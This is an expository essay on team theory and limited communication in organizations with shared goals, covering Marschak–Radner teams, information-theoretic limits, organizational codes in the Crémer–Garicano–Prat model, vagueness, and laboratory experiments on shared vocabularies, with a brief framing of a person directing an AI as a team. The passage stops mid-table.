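# Costly and limited communication in organizations that share a single goal

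## Why a team with one goal still loses information

Team theory is the branch of economics that studies organizations whose members want the same outcome but know different things. Jacob Marschak introduced it in 1955, and he and Roy Radner gave it its standard form in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests", a definition that *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011) lists alongside several looser ones. *Modeling Social Organizations as Communication Networks* (Wolpert, Grana and colleagues, 2017) divides theories of the firm into incentive models, in which managers and subordinates have conflicting goals, and team models, in which they share goals and the problem is coordination and limited information.

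The case of a person directing an AI system through short prompts and occasional corrections belongs in the second family if the system has exactly the same goals as the person. The person is the *principal*, whose needs the work should serve, and the system is the *agent*, which acts for the principal. An agent whose payoff is identical to its principal's is *perfectly aligned*, and the two form a team. A *channel* is the means by which one member informs another, with whatever limit or cost it has. A perfectly aligned agent can still do the wrong thing because the channel did not carry the information the agent needed. Someone who sees only the bad result may easily mistake this for a difference in goals.

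### The team model

A team faces a state of the world, $x$, that no member fully knows. All members share a *prior*, the probabilities they attach to the possible states before any message arrives. Member $i$ observes something about the state, $y_i$, and acts according to a decision rule $\gamma_i$, which assigns an action to every possible observation. There is one payoff function, $u$, for everybody. The team's problem is to choose all the rules together, in advance, so as to maximize

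$$E\big[u(x,\gamma_1(y_1),\dots,\gamma_n(y_n))\big].$$

The restriction that matters is that $\gamma_i$ may depend on $y_i$ and on nothing else. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, calls this informational feasibility and shows its price in a small example. Several managers each hold a supply of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so its output equals the smallest amount that any manager delivers. Whatever manager $i$ keeps back earns $w_i$ per unit in another use, and the $w_i$ sum to less than 1, so that joint production is worth having. Each manager knows only their own supply. Arrow proves that the best rule is a common ceiling $x^*$: deliver everything up to $x^*$ and keep the rest. If $P_i(y)$ is the probability that manager $i$ holds more than $y$, and the supplies are independent, the ceiling solves

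$$\prod_i P_i(x^*)=\sum_i w_iP_i(x^*).$$

With two managers, supplies equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and $w_1=w_2=1/4$, the condition becomes $(1-x^*)^2=\tfrac12(1-x^*)$, and the ceiling is 1/2. The team then earns 17/48 on average, about 0.354. It would earn 20/48, about 0.417, if each manager knew both supplies, and 12/48 with no joint production. When both managers hold 0.9, each follows the best rule available and delivers 0.5, so the team earns 0.7 when it could have earned 0.9.

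### Why nobody gains by lying

In an ordinary firm, a manager may have reason to mislead head office. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a conglomerate in which each subunit keeps its own profit and the head makes a central decision based on the managers' messages. A false message can raise one subunit's profit while lowering the total. Members of a team have no such motive because, as Groves notes, their interests do not conflict. Suppose they have settled on the rules with the highest attainable expected payoff. A member who lies replaces one of those rules with another, which cannot raise the team's expected payoff. Since the liar's payoff is the team's payoff, the liar gains nothing. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) makes the same point about games with common payoffs, where the best equilibrium gives the same payoff as the best outcome the players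 could reach by any means.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002) prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that when messages are free, reporting every observation truthfully does at least as well as any other policy, including silence and lying. Their proof starts with any scheme of partial or false messages that earns the team some amount $K$. If the members report everything instead, each listener can work out which message the old scheme would have produced and act as they would have acted on it. The team still earns $K$, and it may be able to use the extra information to earn more.

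Even a modest conflict of interest limits how much a sender can tell a listener. In the standard model of strategic advice, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener acts on what the sender says. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives how many distinct messages are possible in equilibrium when the actions the two want differ by $\mu$ on average. An equilibrium with $j$ messages exists only if $\mu<1/(2j(j-1))$. Two messages require $\mu$ below 1/4, three require it below 1/12, and four below 1/24. With no conflict, the sender can reveal the number exactly.

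The no-lying argument requires members to have identical payoffs, including any private costs. Blanes i Vidal and Möller, in *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, model colleagues who share a goal but each bear the cost of their own effort in carrying out the decision. A member who learns that the favoured project is the worse one may keep quiet to avoid discouraging the others. The group can then choose the worse project even though every member privately knows it is worse. This group is not a team by Marschak and Radner's definition, because its members bear separate effort costs.

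Honest members can also use a good channel badly. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) points out that games of common interest usually have many equilibria, because swapping the messages, along with the responses to them, turns one equilibrium into another. If a principal writes "urgent" for work due today and the agent reads it as work due this week, each is following a rule that would work well with a different partner. The two can also get stuck if the listener ignores all messages, because the speaker then has no reason to choose them carefully, which leaves the listener no reason to start paying attention. A team's losses therefore come from the channel, from how members use it, or from the difficulty of working out the best rules.

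### Measuring and limiting a channel

Claude Shannon's theory of communication supplies the units. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a state with probabilities $p(x)$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Eight equally likely states have 3 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a listener who knows those odds can usually guess the answer. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which a message $M$ reduces the receiver's uncertainty, $I(X;M)=H(X)-H(X\mid M)$. A message that names the correct half of the eight states leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the reply is wrong one time in ten, the reply carries about 0.53 bits.

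The number of bits in a message does not measure its importance. In *Information and Economic Behavior*, Arrow (1973) describes a large manufacturer who thinks the price of its product is equally likely to rise or fall. Learning which will happen conveys one bit, the same as seeing how a coin lands. Arrow concludes that Shannon's measure may suit the cost of information but not its value, and that a model has to include the two separately.

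The simplest limit on a channel is a maximum number of words. With $m$ words, a message carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, however much the speaker knows. A model can instead impose a penalty $\lambda$ on each bit and have the team maximize $E[u]-\lambda I(X;M)$. Members then do better to stay silent when a message would barely improve the outcome, whereas with only a cap they lose nothing by using every word on every occasion. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a model with both features, the Dec-POMDP-Com, which gives team members a fixed alphabet of messages and a cost function for sending them.

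The remaining limit is time. Economists usually assume that a centre and its managers exchange messages until everyone knows enough to decide optimally. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) ask what happens when decisions are due before the exchange has finished. A deadline limits how many bits the members can send, and it also makes the order matter, because the messages they planned to send last never arrive.

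### What one more bit is worth

Suppose a principal knows which of 8 equally likely states holds, and an agent earns 1 for naming that state and 0 otherwise. The principal can send only $b$ bits, so the agent receives one of $2^b$ messages and has at most $2^b$ different responses, each right in a single state. The success rate is therefore at most $2^b/8$. The pair reaches this rate if they divide the states into $2^b$ equal groups, the principal names the group containing the true state, and the agent guesses a state from that group.

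Now suppose the state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the agent's action. With $m$ words, the best plan divides the range into $m$ equal intervals and assigns one word to each, and the agent responds to a word by choosing the midpoint of its interval. The average squared error within an interval of width $1/m$ is $(1/m)^2/12$, so the average loss is $1/(12m^2)$.

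| Bits | Words | Success rate, 8 states | Gain from the last bit | Squared error, number in [0,1] | Reduction from the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | – | 0.0833 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0052 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 |

In the matching problem, the third bit is worth four times as much as the first. In the estimation problem, the first bit removes three quarters of the loss, and each later bit removes three quarters of what remains. The channel is the same in both, but close answers have value only in the estimation problem. Half of a door code is nearly useless, while a rough idea of how long a document should be gives a writer most of the benefit of knowing the exact length. The harm a short message does to a team therefore can't be judged without knowing the payoff.

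In the estimation problem, the error also depends on how the team uses the channel. If two words split the range at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the error is 0.0308, nearly 50% higher than under the best two-word plan, even though both plans use the same number of bits.

In both columns more words never hurt, and this holds for teams in general. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures*, describe the usual argument that a member who receives extra information can choose to ignore it. Every set of rules available before the message is still available after it, so the best attainable payoff cannot fall. The argument holds only if the message is free and the member can ignore it without effort. It also applies only to the best attainable payoff, so a team that handles the new message badly can end up worse off.

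The argument does not hold outside teams, because other players respond to what a player knows. In an example from Arrow's 1973 lecture, people who gather different kinds of food insure one another against weather that favours some foods over others. Then an accurate forecast goes on sale. Each person has a private reason to buy it, but once enough people do, nobody will insure against a risk whose outcome they already know. Everyone has then lost the insurance and paid for the forecast. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) constructs a game between two teams in which more information hurts every decision-maker on both sides.

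### Why organizations economize on communication

Real organizations do not share everything, although a team with one goal should if free messages can only help. Arrow explains why in the 1973 lecture and in *The Limits of Organization* (1974). A human mind can take in only so many signals, however good the technology becomes. An organization gets round this limit by having many people observe different things. But their observations are most useful when combined, so the members need channels between them, and channels are costly. If every member passed on every signal, the organization would handle more information in total than its members would have handled separately. Arrow concludes that joining together saves effort only if the messages inside the organization are summaries.

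Most summaries lose relevant information, though in some statistical problems two numbers, an estimate and an indication of its reliability, can replace a sample of many observations without losing any. Members must also learn a *code*, an agreed division of possible situations into classes with one word for each, and they cannot recover the effort of learning it if conditions change. Arrow thought that this could make an organization rigid, leaving it with a code that fits the conditions of its founding but handles later ones poorly. In this account, the firm is a network with missing connections, so one department may notice that a material has become more expensive while the others carry on as before.

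### How hard the best rules are to find

The argument that nobody gains by lying assumed that the members had found the best rules. Pynadath and Tambe analyzed how hard that is for teams that observe, talk and act over many steps. When communication is costly or impossible, and no member can see the whole state alone, deciding whether any set of rules reaches a given payoff is in general NEXP-complete, so provably no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With free communication the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as planning for a single decision-maker with imperfect sight, because members who share everything can plan as one. If their pooled observations also identify the state, the problem becomes P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists, though Pynadath and Tambe warn that it may still take impractically long when there are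 very many states. Easier planning does not always mean a higher payoff, since switching off all the sensors also simplifies planning but presumably lowers the payoff.

Costly messages are hard to plan for because each member must allow for everything the others may have seen, and must decide what their silence implies. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, confirm that choosing jointly what to say and what to do is intractable in general. They give algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, only somewhat slower than polynomial, for several problems in which a member whose observations depend on a colleague's action also knows what the colleague knew when choosing it. Even with a single round of decisions, the general problem is NP-hard, according to a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans cited in *Sufficient Statistics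 for Team Decision Problems*. Radner found an easier case, in which the best rules are linear functions because all the uncertainty is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic.

People do not find the best rules easily either. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports an experiment in which sixty business and government executives designed an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few calculated anything, and most relied on rules of thumb about what to observe and whom to tell. Ten percent recommended the design that team theory identifies as optimal.

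## Choosing a vocabulary when only a few words can be learned

Arrow described organizational codes but gave no model of them. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) supplied one in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2007. They ask which words a team should learn if each member can learn only a few. Everyone in the model wants the same thing, so any loss comes from the vocabulary.

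### The salesman and the engineer

A salesman meets clients, and an engineer solves their problems. Each client brings a problem $x$ from a finite set $X$, with probability $f_x$. The salesman understands the problem but cannot fully describe it to the engineer, so the two agree on a code before any client arrives. They divide $X$ into classes $W_1,\dots,W_K$ and give each class a word, where $K$ is the largest number of words a person can learn.

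An engineer who hears word $k$ knows only that the problem lies somewhere in $W_k$, and still has to find out which one it is. The work this takes is the *diagnosis cost*, $d(n_k)$. It rises with the word's *breadth* $n_k$, the number of problems the word covers. If the salesman uses word $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected diagnosis cost is

$$D=\sum_k p_k\,d(n_k),$$

and the best code is the one that makes $D$ smallest. Crémer and colleagues assume that every client is worth serving, so the team never saves on diagnosis by turning people away.

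Crémer, Garicano and Prat give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist. The vaguer the referral letter, the more tests the specialist has to run. In an earlier version of the paper, *Codes in Organizations* (2005), they use an interior decorator who telephones a craftsman about a door knob. The craftsman takes every knob in the warehouse that fits the description to the client's house. They add that $d$ can also stand for a poor fit. An engineer who cannot search further delivers something that only roughly suits the client, and the fit is worse when the word is broader.

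Because the size of the vocabulary is fixed, the team can't communicate everything and has to choose which information it can best do without. This differs from the problem Shannon studied, since in information theory the sender usually has to transmit everything and looks for the shortest way to do it.

### Narrow words for frequent problems

Suppose a unit faces problems 1 to 4, with frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. It can learn two words, and diagnosing a problem costs $d(n)=n$ when the word used covers $n$ problems. If one word names problem 2 and the other covers problems 1, 3 and 4, the expected cost is $0.1\times1+0.9\times3=2.8$. If one word instead names problem 1 and the other covers problems 2, 3 and 4, the expected cost falls to $0.7\times1+0.3\times3=1.6$.

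The same exchange improves any code that puts a more frequent problem under a broader word. If the words have breadths $n>n'$, and the problems have frequencies $f>f'$, moving the frequent problem to the narrow word and the rare one to the broad word saves

$$[d(n)-d(n')]\,(f-f').$$

Both factors are positive, so the original code was not the best. In the example the saving is $(3-1)\times(0.7-0.1)=1.2$. This gives a method for finding the best code, set out in the first draft of *Codes in Organizations* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2003). For each possible list of breadths, one assigns the most frequent problems to the narrowest word, the next most frequent to the next narrowest, and so on, then compares the resulting costs. Unit A has only two possible lists. Breadths of 1 and 3 cost 1.6, and breadths of 2 and 2 cost 2.0.

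The team may still use its broad words often, since a word covering many rare problems could come up a lot. Crémer and colleagues prove that the team uses the broader of two words less often when it covers at least two more problems than the other and each extra problem adds at least as much to the diagnosis cost as the one before. If the team used the broader word more often, it could reduce that cost by moving a problem from the broader word to the narrower one. The 2003 draft of their paper illustrates the difference between breadth and frequency with Dutch weather. "Drizzle" and "hurricane" are equally narrow, but people use "drizzle" constantly and "hurricane" hardly ever.

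Under the model, the team should have no separate word for hurricanes, because they almost never happen and the team can learn only a few words. The formula produces this result because it treats a delay in diagnosing a hurricane as no worse than a delay in diagnosing drizzle. The fix is to multiply each problem's frequency by the harm done by each unit of delay in diagnosing it, then apply the exchange argument to the products. If delay is ten times as harmful for unit A's fourth problem as for the others, that problem has a weight of 1.0, against 0.7 for the most common one, and should have the narrow word to itself.

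### How much each extra word saves

The value of a vocabulary also depends on how predictable the work is. Crémer and colleagues call an environment simpler when the likely problems are more likely and the rare ones rarer. Making the environment simpler never raises the cost of the best code. For example, with three problems, two words and $d(n)=n$, if one problem has probability $p$ above 1/3 and the other two are equally likely, the lowest cost is $2-p$, which falls as $p$ rises.

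Unit A is a fairly simple environment. A unit whose four problems are equally likely is the most complex one possible.

| Words | Lowest cost, unit A | Saved by the last word | Lowest cost, equally likely problems | Saved by the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | – |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two columns must match at one word and at four, because the engineer always searches everything with one word and never searches with four, whatever the frequencies. In between, the engineer searches less in the simple environment. Going from one word to a few therefore reduces searching more in simple environments, while going from a few words to a complete vocabulary reduces it more in complex ones.

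This affects how many words a team should learn when learning is costly. If each word beyond the first costs 2.2 to learn, unit A should learn a second word, but the unit with equally likely problems should not. If each costs 0.45, unit A should still learn only two words, while the other unit should learn all four.

### Why the model has no dialects

Suppose one engineer works with two salesmen who meet the same problems in different proportions. Each salesman could have a dialect suited to their own clients, but the engineer would have to understand both, so every word in either dialect would count towards the engineer's limit of $K$.

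Crémer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example of six problems and an engineer who can learn five words. Salesman A groups the problems as {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6}, and salesman B groups them as {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}. If B also learns {1,4}, one of the narrowest words the two do not share, B's code becomes {1,4}, {2,3}, {5,6}. The engineer still has five words to learn, because two new words replace B's two old ones, and every problem B reports now comes under a narrower word. Repeating this step never makes any word broader, and the process ends only when both salesmen use the same code. If all six problems are equally likely and $d(n)=n$, the diagnosis cost starts at 2 for A's clients and 3 for B's. The best common code has four words for single problems and one for a pair, which lowers the cost to 4/3 for both.

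The best common code is the one that would suit a single salesman who met both sets of clients, with each set weighted by its size. It fits the average client, so clients whose needs are unusual across the whole organization tend to be described by a broad word.

Real organizations are full of dialects, and Crémer and colleagues admit that their result is "too strong". If learning more words is possible but takes effort, the engineer should learn more of them than either salesman. If people differ in ability, the team should give the engineer's job to whoever can learn the most. In either case, the salesmen would share some words, and each would keep special ones for problems he sees far more often than the other does. Crémer and colleagues defend the weaker claim that the returns to variety fall steeply because each dialect uses up memory that the others need. Even this claim depends on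 a tight limit on how many words the listener can learn. An engineer who could learn $2K$ words could keep a complete code for each salesman, and a language model that has absorbed the jargon of many trades is closer to that engineer than to the one Crémer and colleagues describe.

### Separate codes, a common code or a translator

Two units, each with its own salesman and engineer, can do without a common code, but then they cannot help each other. Crémer and colleagues assume that an engineer can serve one client per period, and that a salesman attracts no clients with probability $p$, one with probability $1-2p$ and two with probability $p$. Separate units serve $2(1-p)$ clients on average. If a busy unit can pass its surplus client to an idle one, the two together serve an average of $2(1-p+p^2)$, which is $1+p^2/(1-p)$ times as many. To pass a client on, the salesman must be able to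 describe the client's problem to the other unit's engineer.

Let a solved problem earn 1, and let each unit of diagnosis cost $\delta$. Write $q$ for the number of clients that the separate units serve and $Q$ for the number they serve together, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ for the two units' shares of clients, and $D^*(f)$ for the diagnosis cost of the best code when problems have frequencies $f$. The profits are

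$$\Pi_{\text{separate}}=q\,[1-\delta(\phi_AD^*(f_A)+\phi_BD^*(f_B))],$$

$$\Pi_{\text{common}}=Q\,[1-\delta D^*(\phi_Af_A+\phi_Bf_B)].$$

A common code never has a lower average diagnosis cost than the separate codes two units would choose for themselves, since each unit could have chosen the common code on its own. Sharing a code brings in more clients but can raise the diagnosis cost for each. It becomes more attractive when diagnosis costs are low, when cooperation brings in many extra clients, or when the two units have similar problems.

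Suppose unit B has unit A's frequencies in reverse, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the units have equal numbers of clients. Separately, each unit gives its most common problem its own word and has a diagnosis cost of 1.6. In the combined population the frequencies are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A code that gives one of the two common problems its own word costs $0.4+0.6\times3=2.2$, so the best shared code has two words of breadth 2 and costs 2.0. Suppose cooperation lets the firm serve 1.4 times as many clients, which requires $p$ to be about 0.46. Then profit per client served under separation is $1-1.6\delta$ if the units stay separate and $1.4-2.8\delta$ if they merge. Merging is more profitable only if $\delta$ is below 1/3.

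The model also has a lower limit of 1/4 on $\delta$. If $\delta$ were smaller, an engineer could profitably take a client whom nobody had described, because searching all four problems would cost less than the client was worth. Cooperation would then not require messages.

The firm can also hire a translator, a fifth person who knows both codes. A salesman with a surplus client describes the problem to the translator in his own unit's words. The translator works out exactly what the problem is, at no diagnosis cost in the basic model, and passes it on in the other unit's words. Each unit can then keep its own code, but that code now has to suit the mix of clients its engineer serves. In the example, each engineer draws about 71 percent of those clients (1/1.4) from its own unit, so engineer A meets the four problems with frequencies of about 0.529, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.271. Naming the first problem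 alone is still the best plan, but its diagnosis cost is now 1.943, barely less than that of the common code.

If the translator's fee is $\tau$, profit with a translator is $1.4-2.72\delta-\tau$. This is higher than profit with a common code when $\delta>12.5\tau$, and higher than profit with separation when $\delta<(0.4-\tau)/1.12$. Both conditions can hold only if $\tau$ is below about 0.027. With a fee of 0.022, for example, the translator is more profitable than both alternatives when $\delta$ is between 0.275 and 0.3375.

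| Unit cost of diagnosis, δ | Separate codes | Common code | Translator, fee 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.584 | **0.672** | 0.671 |
| 0.30 | 0.520 | 0.560 | **0.562** |
| 0.32 | 0.488 | 0.504 | **0.508** |
| 0.40 | **0.360** | 0.280 | 0.290 |

Crémer and colleagues prove that this order holds in general: as diagnosis becomes more expensive, a firm with a cheap enough translator should go from a common code to a translator and then to separation. The translator has only a small advantage in this example because more than a quarter of each engineer's clients come from the other unit, so the separate codes it lets the units keep are hardly specialized.

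If the translator is interpreted as a manager, the model makes a prediction about information technology. When technology makes searching easier, a broad word does less harm, so firms should adopt common codes and need fewer managers to interpret between departments. The main example is Microsoft. In 1994 its business units kept financial records in their own categories, and it had eighteen separate personnel databases. Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, imposed common categories, and afterwards managers could read one another's figures and act on them directly. The head of the German business objected that the local system captured nuances of the German market, and losing such nuances is the loss of precision that the model predicts. Four companies that designed the B-2 bomber used a shared engineering database, which similarly reduced the need for a single authority over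 them.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The Microsoft story comes from the executive who made the change, and Crémer and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they cite between cheaper information, common codes and decentralization do not establish causation. The B-2 companies were not a team in the strict sense. The shared system was the one Northrop already used, and the Air Force had to subsidize training at two of the others. The 2005 version of the paper explains that when separate firms adopt a code one after another, the first can skew it towards its own clients, whereas a team would give everyone's clients equal weight.

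### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq, killing everyone aboard. It happened in daylight, the crews were experienced, and an Air Force radar plane was monitoring both groups of aircraft. Investigators found no individual guilty. Crémer and colleagues, drawing on Scott Snook's book about the accident, attribute it partly to words and signals that the two services understood differently.

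Standing orders barred aircraft from the zone until fighters had checked it for enemy radar. The Air Force counted helicopters as aircraft, so the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters in the area. Army pilots did not count them, so the helicopter pilots did not think they were breaking the order. The Army used the abbreviation for "area of responsibility" to mean the area outside northern Iraq, while the Air Force used it to mean the area inside. The services also followed different rules for the electronic signals that identify aircraft as friendly, so the helicopters gave the wrong reply when the fighters queried them.

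The two services had a detailed common plan, but it had not replaced either one's habits. Crémer and colleagues conclude that lacking a common code can do great harm, but that imposing one on very different services has serious drawbacks. These drawbacks limit how much a single organization can usefully contain.

The accident fits the conclusion better than it fits the model. In the model, a listener who hears a broad word knows that it is broad and spends effort to find out more. Here each side thought the word was already clear, so neither saw a need to investigate. The example of units A and B shows how much worse this can be. Salesman B might say "type one" for B's most common problem and "type two" for the rest. Engineer A uses the same two labels for A's own classes and, taking the message at face value, would look in the wrong class for 80 percent of B's clients. Separate codes are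 safe in the model only because the units communicate solely through a translator.

### How a team can settle on a poor code

Crémer and colleagues assume that the organization picks the best code and everyone adopts it. Wernerfelt (2004), in *Organizational Languages*, instead lets each member of a team choose how to communicate. The members are trying to coordinate but have time only for sequences of coarse messages. They may gain from using the same code as their colleagues, so there can be several stable outcomes, some more efficient than others. Suppose a repair firm's staff all sort complaints by the date they arrived. A technician who starts sorting them by type of fault helps nobody until the others follow, even if everyone would be better off with the new system. Wernerfelt's 2003 draft adds that different codes may survive within one team only if coordination matters much more among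 some members than among others. That would help to explain why coordination is harder between divisions than within them.

*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) shows that a code can also be poor when speaker and listener are coordinated, in situations that vary continuously. In its model, a speaker sees a point in some space, such as a shade of colour or a mixture of skills, and has only a few words to describe it. The listener responds to each word with one point, its *prototype*. Both lose more the further the prototype is from the point the speaker saw. It therefore helps to use the same word for similar points, whereas in the salesman example any two problems could share a word.

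The speaker should use the word whose prototype is nearest to the truth, which divides the space into regions with straight boundaries, known as a Voronoi tessellation. For each word, the listener should choose the prototype with the lowest expected loss over that word's region, which is the region's average if loss is the squared distance. A language is an equilibrium when both rules hold. For a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and two words with a boundary at $c$, the prototypes are $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$. The boundary has to lie halfway between them, so $c=(1/2+c)/2$. The only solution is $c=1/2$, the same equal division that minimized the error earlier.

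In two dimensions there can be more than one solution. With two words, a unit square has two equilibria, apart from mirror images. One cuts the square into two equal rectangles, with an average squared error of 5/48, or about 0.104. The other cuts it along the diagonal, with an error of 1/9, or about 0.111. Jäger and colleagues model users who gradually imitate whichever ways of speaking work best, and show that the diagonal language is unstable under small changes. In a rectangle, however, an inefficient language can be stable. If the sides are 1.2 and 1, splitting the longer side gives an error of 0.113 and splitting the shorter side gives 0.141, but every small adjustment to either language makes it worse. People who share a goal can therefore keep sorting their work by the less informative of two features, because they can't improve the code bit by bit and would have to replace it all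 at once.

When some points are more frequent than others, simulations by Jäger and colleagues produce small regions where points are common and large regions where they are rare, consistent with the salesman's code. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* extends the model to words that a listener may mishear. The best speakers then choose words that sound different from each other for states that would be harmful to confuse. If necessary, they also use the words for average states less often and those for extreme states more often.

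### Broad words and vague words

The broad words that Crémer and colleagues call vague have exact boundaries. An engineer who hears "problem 2, 3 or 4" still has to work out which one it is, but it is always clear whether the phrase applies. Everyday words such as "tall" have no exact boundary. In *Why is Language Vague?*, first written in 1999, Lipman (2025) argues that this is hard to explain when speaker and listener want the same thing, and he says in the abstract that he does not know the answer.

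Lipman treats a word as vague when the speaker sometimes uses it for a given case and sometimes does not. Suppose three heights, 180, 185 and 190 centimetres, are equally likely, and the speaker says "short" for 180, "tall" for 190, and tosses a coin for 185. If the listener guesses the height so as to minimize the average squared error, that error is about 5.6. If the speaker always says "short" for 185, it falls to about 4.2. More generally, a team's payoff from a random rule is the average of its payoffs from the definite rules it randomizes over, so at least one of those definite rules does as well as the random one. This argument applies to a vocabulary of any size, including one with only a few words.

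In Lipman's main example, a listener has to collect a stranger, Mr. X, from an airport. A colleague who knows Mr. X's height can send one of two words. The listener can see who is taller than whom but cannot measure anyone. The best code has a sharp boundary at the population's median height, with one word for heights above it and the other for heights below. The listener approaches the tallest person after the first word and the shortest after the second. With two other people waiting, and all heights between two limits equally likely, this succeeds 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a guess without a message. Another equilibrium, in which the listener sometimes chooses at random, succeeds only about 43 percent of the time.

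Lipman considers the usual defences of vagueness and finds that none fits a standard model. People cannot judge heights exactly, but they could still draw a sharp line through their impressions of height. What counts as tall differs between babies and basketball players, but a code could have a sharp line for each. So many lines would be hard to remember, but that does not explain why a vague meaning would be easier to remember than a line. Lipman suspects that some of these defences are right and that the standard models are wrong about people's mental limits.

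Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply that Lipman should have defined vagueness by what words mean, not by how speakers choose them. A speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half is choosing at random, but both words have exact definitions. For Égré and Spector, a word is vague when its meaning contains a threshold that nobody has fixed. Using this definition, they and two colleagues had earlier found cases in which vague words give a listener strictly more information than precise ones, because the vague words convey how likely the speaker thinks each possibility is. "About twenty people came" suggests that twenty is the most likely number and that numbers further away are less and less likely, whereas "between fifteen and twenty-five" gives only the range.

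The two results are compatible, as Égré and Spector point out. A team that can design its own words could assign one to each class of *beliefs* about attendance, with sharp boundaries between the classes. Lipman's argument would apply to that code, so such a team should avoid vague words. People who have to use English may find that "about twenty" is the best expression available. A vague phrase in a request typed in ordinary language may therefore carry information that would be lost if the person had to choose exact figures.

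### Learning, drift and unknown vocabularies

In the salesman's model, everyone knows the code from the first day, whereas groups in laboratory experiments take many rounds to build one. The model also represents the effort of learning only through the limit $K$, so it cannot show how long a team should keep an old code before learning a new one.

It also holds the frequencies fixed. Suppose unit A learns its best code, and then its problems start arriving with unit B's frequencies. The old code now costs $0.1\times1+0.9\times3=2.8$, while a plain code with two words of breadth 2 would have cost 2.0 both before and after the change. If the team must choose a code in advance and cannot replace it, the specialized code is better only when the chance of such a change is below 1/3. Crémer and colleagues leave the dynamics to later work, but they conjecture that codes last longest where conditions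 hardly change, because a specialized code stays useful, and where conditions are highly unpredictable, because a general code is best throughout.

The model assumes that the listener knows the speaker's vocabulary, which is its most serious omission from the listener's point of view. *Language Barriers*, a 2013 paper by the economists Andreas Blume and Oliver Board, drops this assumption. It treats the set of messages a person can use and understand as private information, and shows that this can impair communication even between people with identical interests. Suppose half of a workshop's jobs are repairs and half are refits. Every client knows the phrase "fix it", but only half know the word "refit", and they use it whenever it applies. A mechanic who hears "refit" can be certain that the job is a refit. When the mechanic hears "fix it", the job is a repair two times in three, and otherwise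 a refit whose owner did not know the word. If the mechanic treats every "fix it" as a repair, a quarter of all jobs go wrong, even though every client is honest and two words are enough to distinguish two kinds of job. Without asking, the mechanic cannot tell whether a client said "fix it" because the job is a repair or because the client does not know the word "refit".

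## Experiments on how groups build a shared code

Unlike the salesman and the engineer, who start work with an agreed code, people in several laboratory experiments had to invent one as they went along. They earned more money the better the code worked.

Most of these experiments also differ from the salesman model in what makes communication hard. In that model, the team can learn only a few words. People in a picture-naming experiment can describe any picture exactly if they take long enough, so a poor code slows them down instead of making them less precise. Camerer and Weber (2003), in the unfinished draft *Organizational codes in the lab*, were struck by how quickly college students gave each of up to 24 pictures its own name. They expect broad words to become useful when there are thousands of situations and some differences between them don't matter, such as whether a customer pays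 with five one-dollar bills or one five-dollar bill.

### Pairs learning to name pictures

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer gave pairs of students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter pointed out 8 of the pictures in a particular order to one member, the manager. The manager described them aloud, and the other member, the employee, had to pick out the same 8 in the same order. Each earned one dollar minus a third of a cent for every second the round took, so a 150-second round paid them 50 cents apiece. Because the two always earned the same amount, they were a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. They played 20 rounds and swapped roles after each.

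The first round took 249 seconds on average, the tenth 95 and the twentieth 48. One pair began by describing a picture's three people, their clothes and hair, where they sat, and the charts on their computers. After several rounds the manager just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor by that name whose class they were both taking.

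There are about 519 million ways to choose 8 pictures out of 16 in order. If all are equally likely, the manager has to convey about 29 bits in both the first round and the last. The pairs therefore sped up from about 0.12 bits per second to 0.60. They lost no precision, but only because both people remembered the earlier rounds. A stranger who heard "PowerPoint" would have had to guess which picture it meant.

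### What happened when two pairs merged

After the twentieth round, Weber and Camerer merged two pairs, choosing one at random to take over the other. One member of the acquiring pair became the permanent manager, and the other remained an employee. One member of the acquired pair joined them as a new employee, and the other dropped out. For ten more rounds, the manager described pictures to both employees at once.

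| Stage | Average time in seconds |
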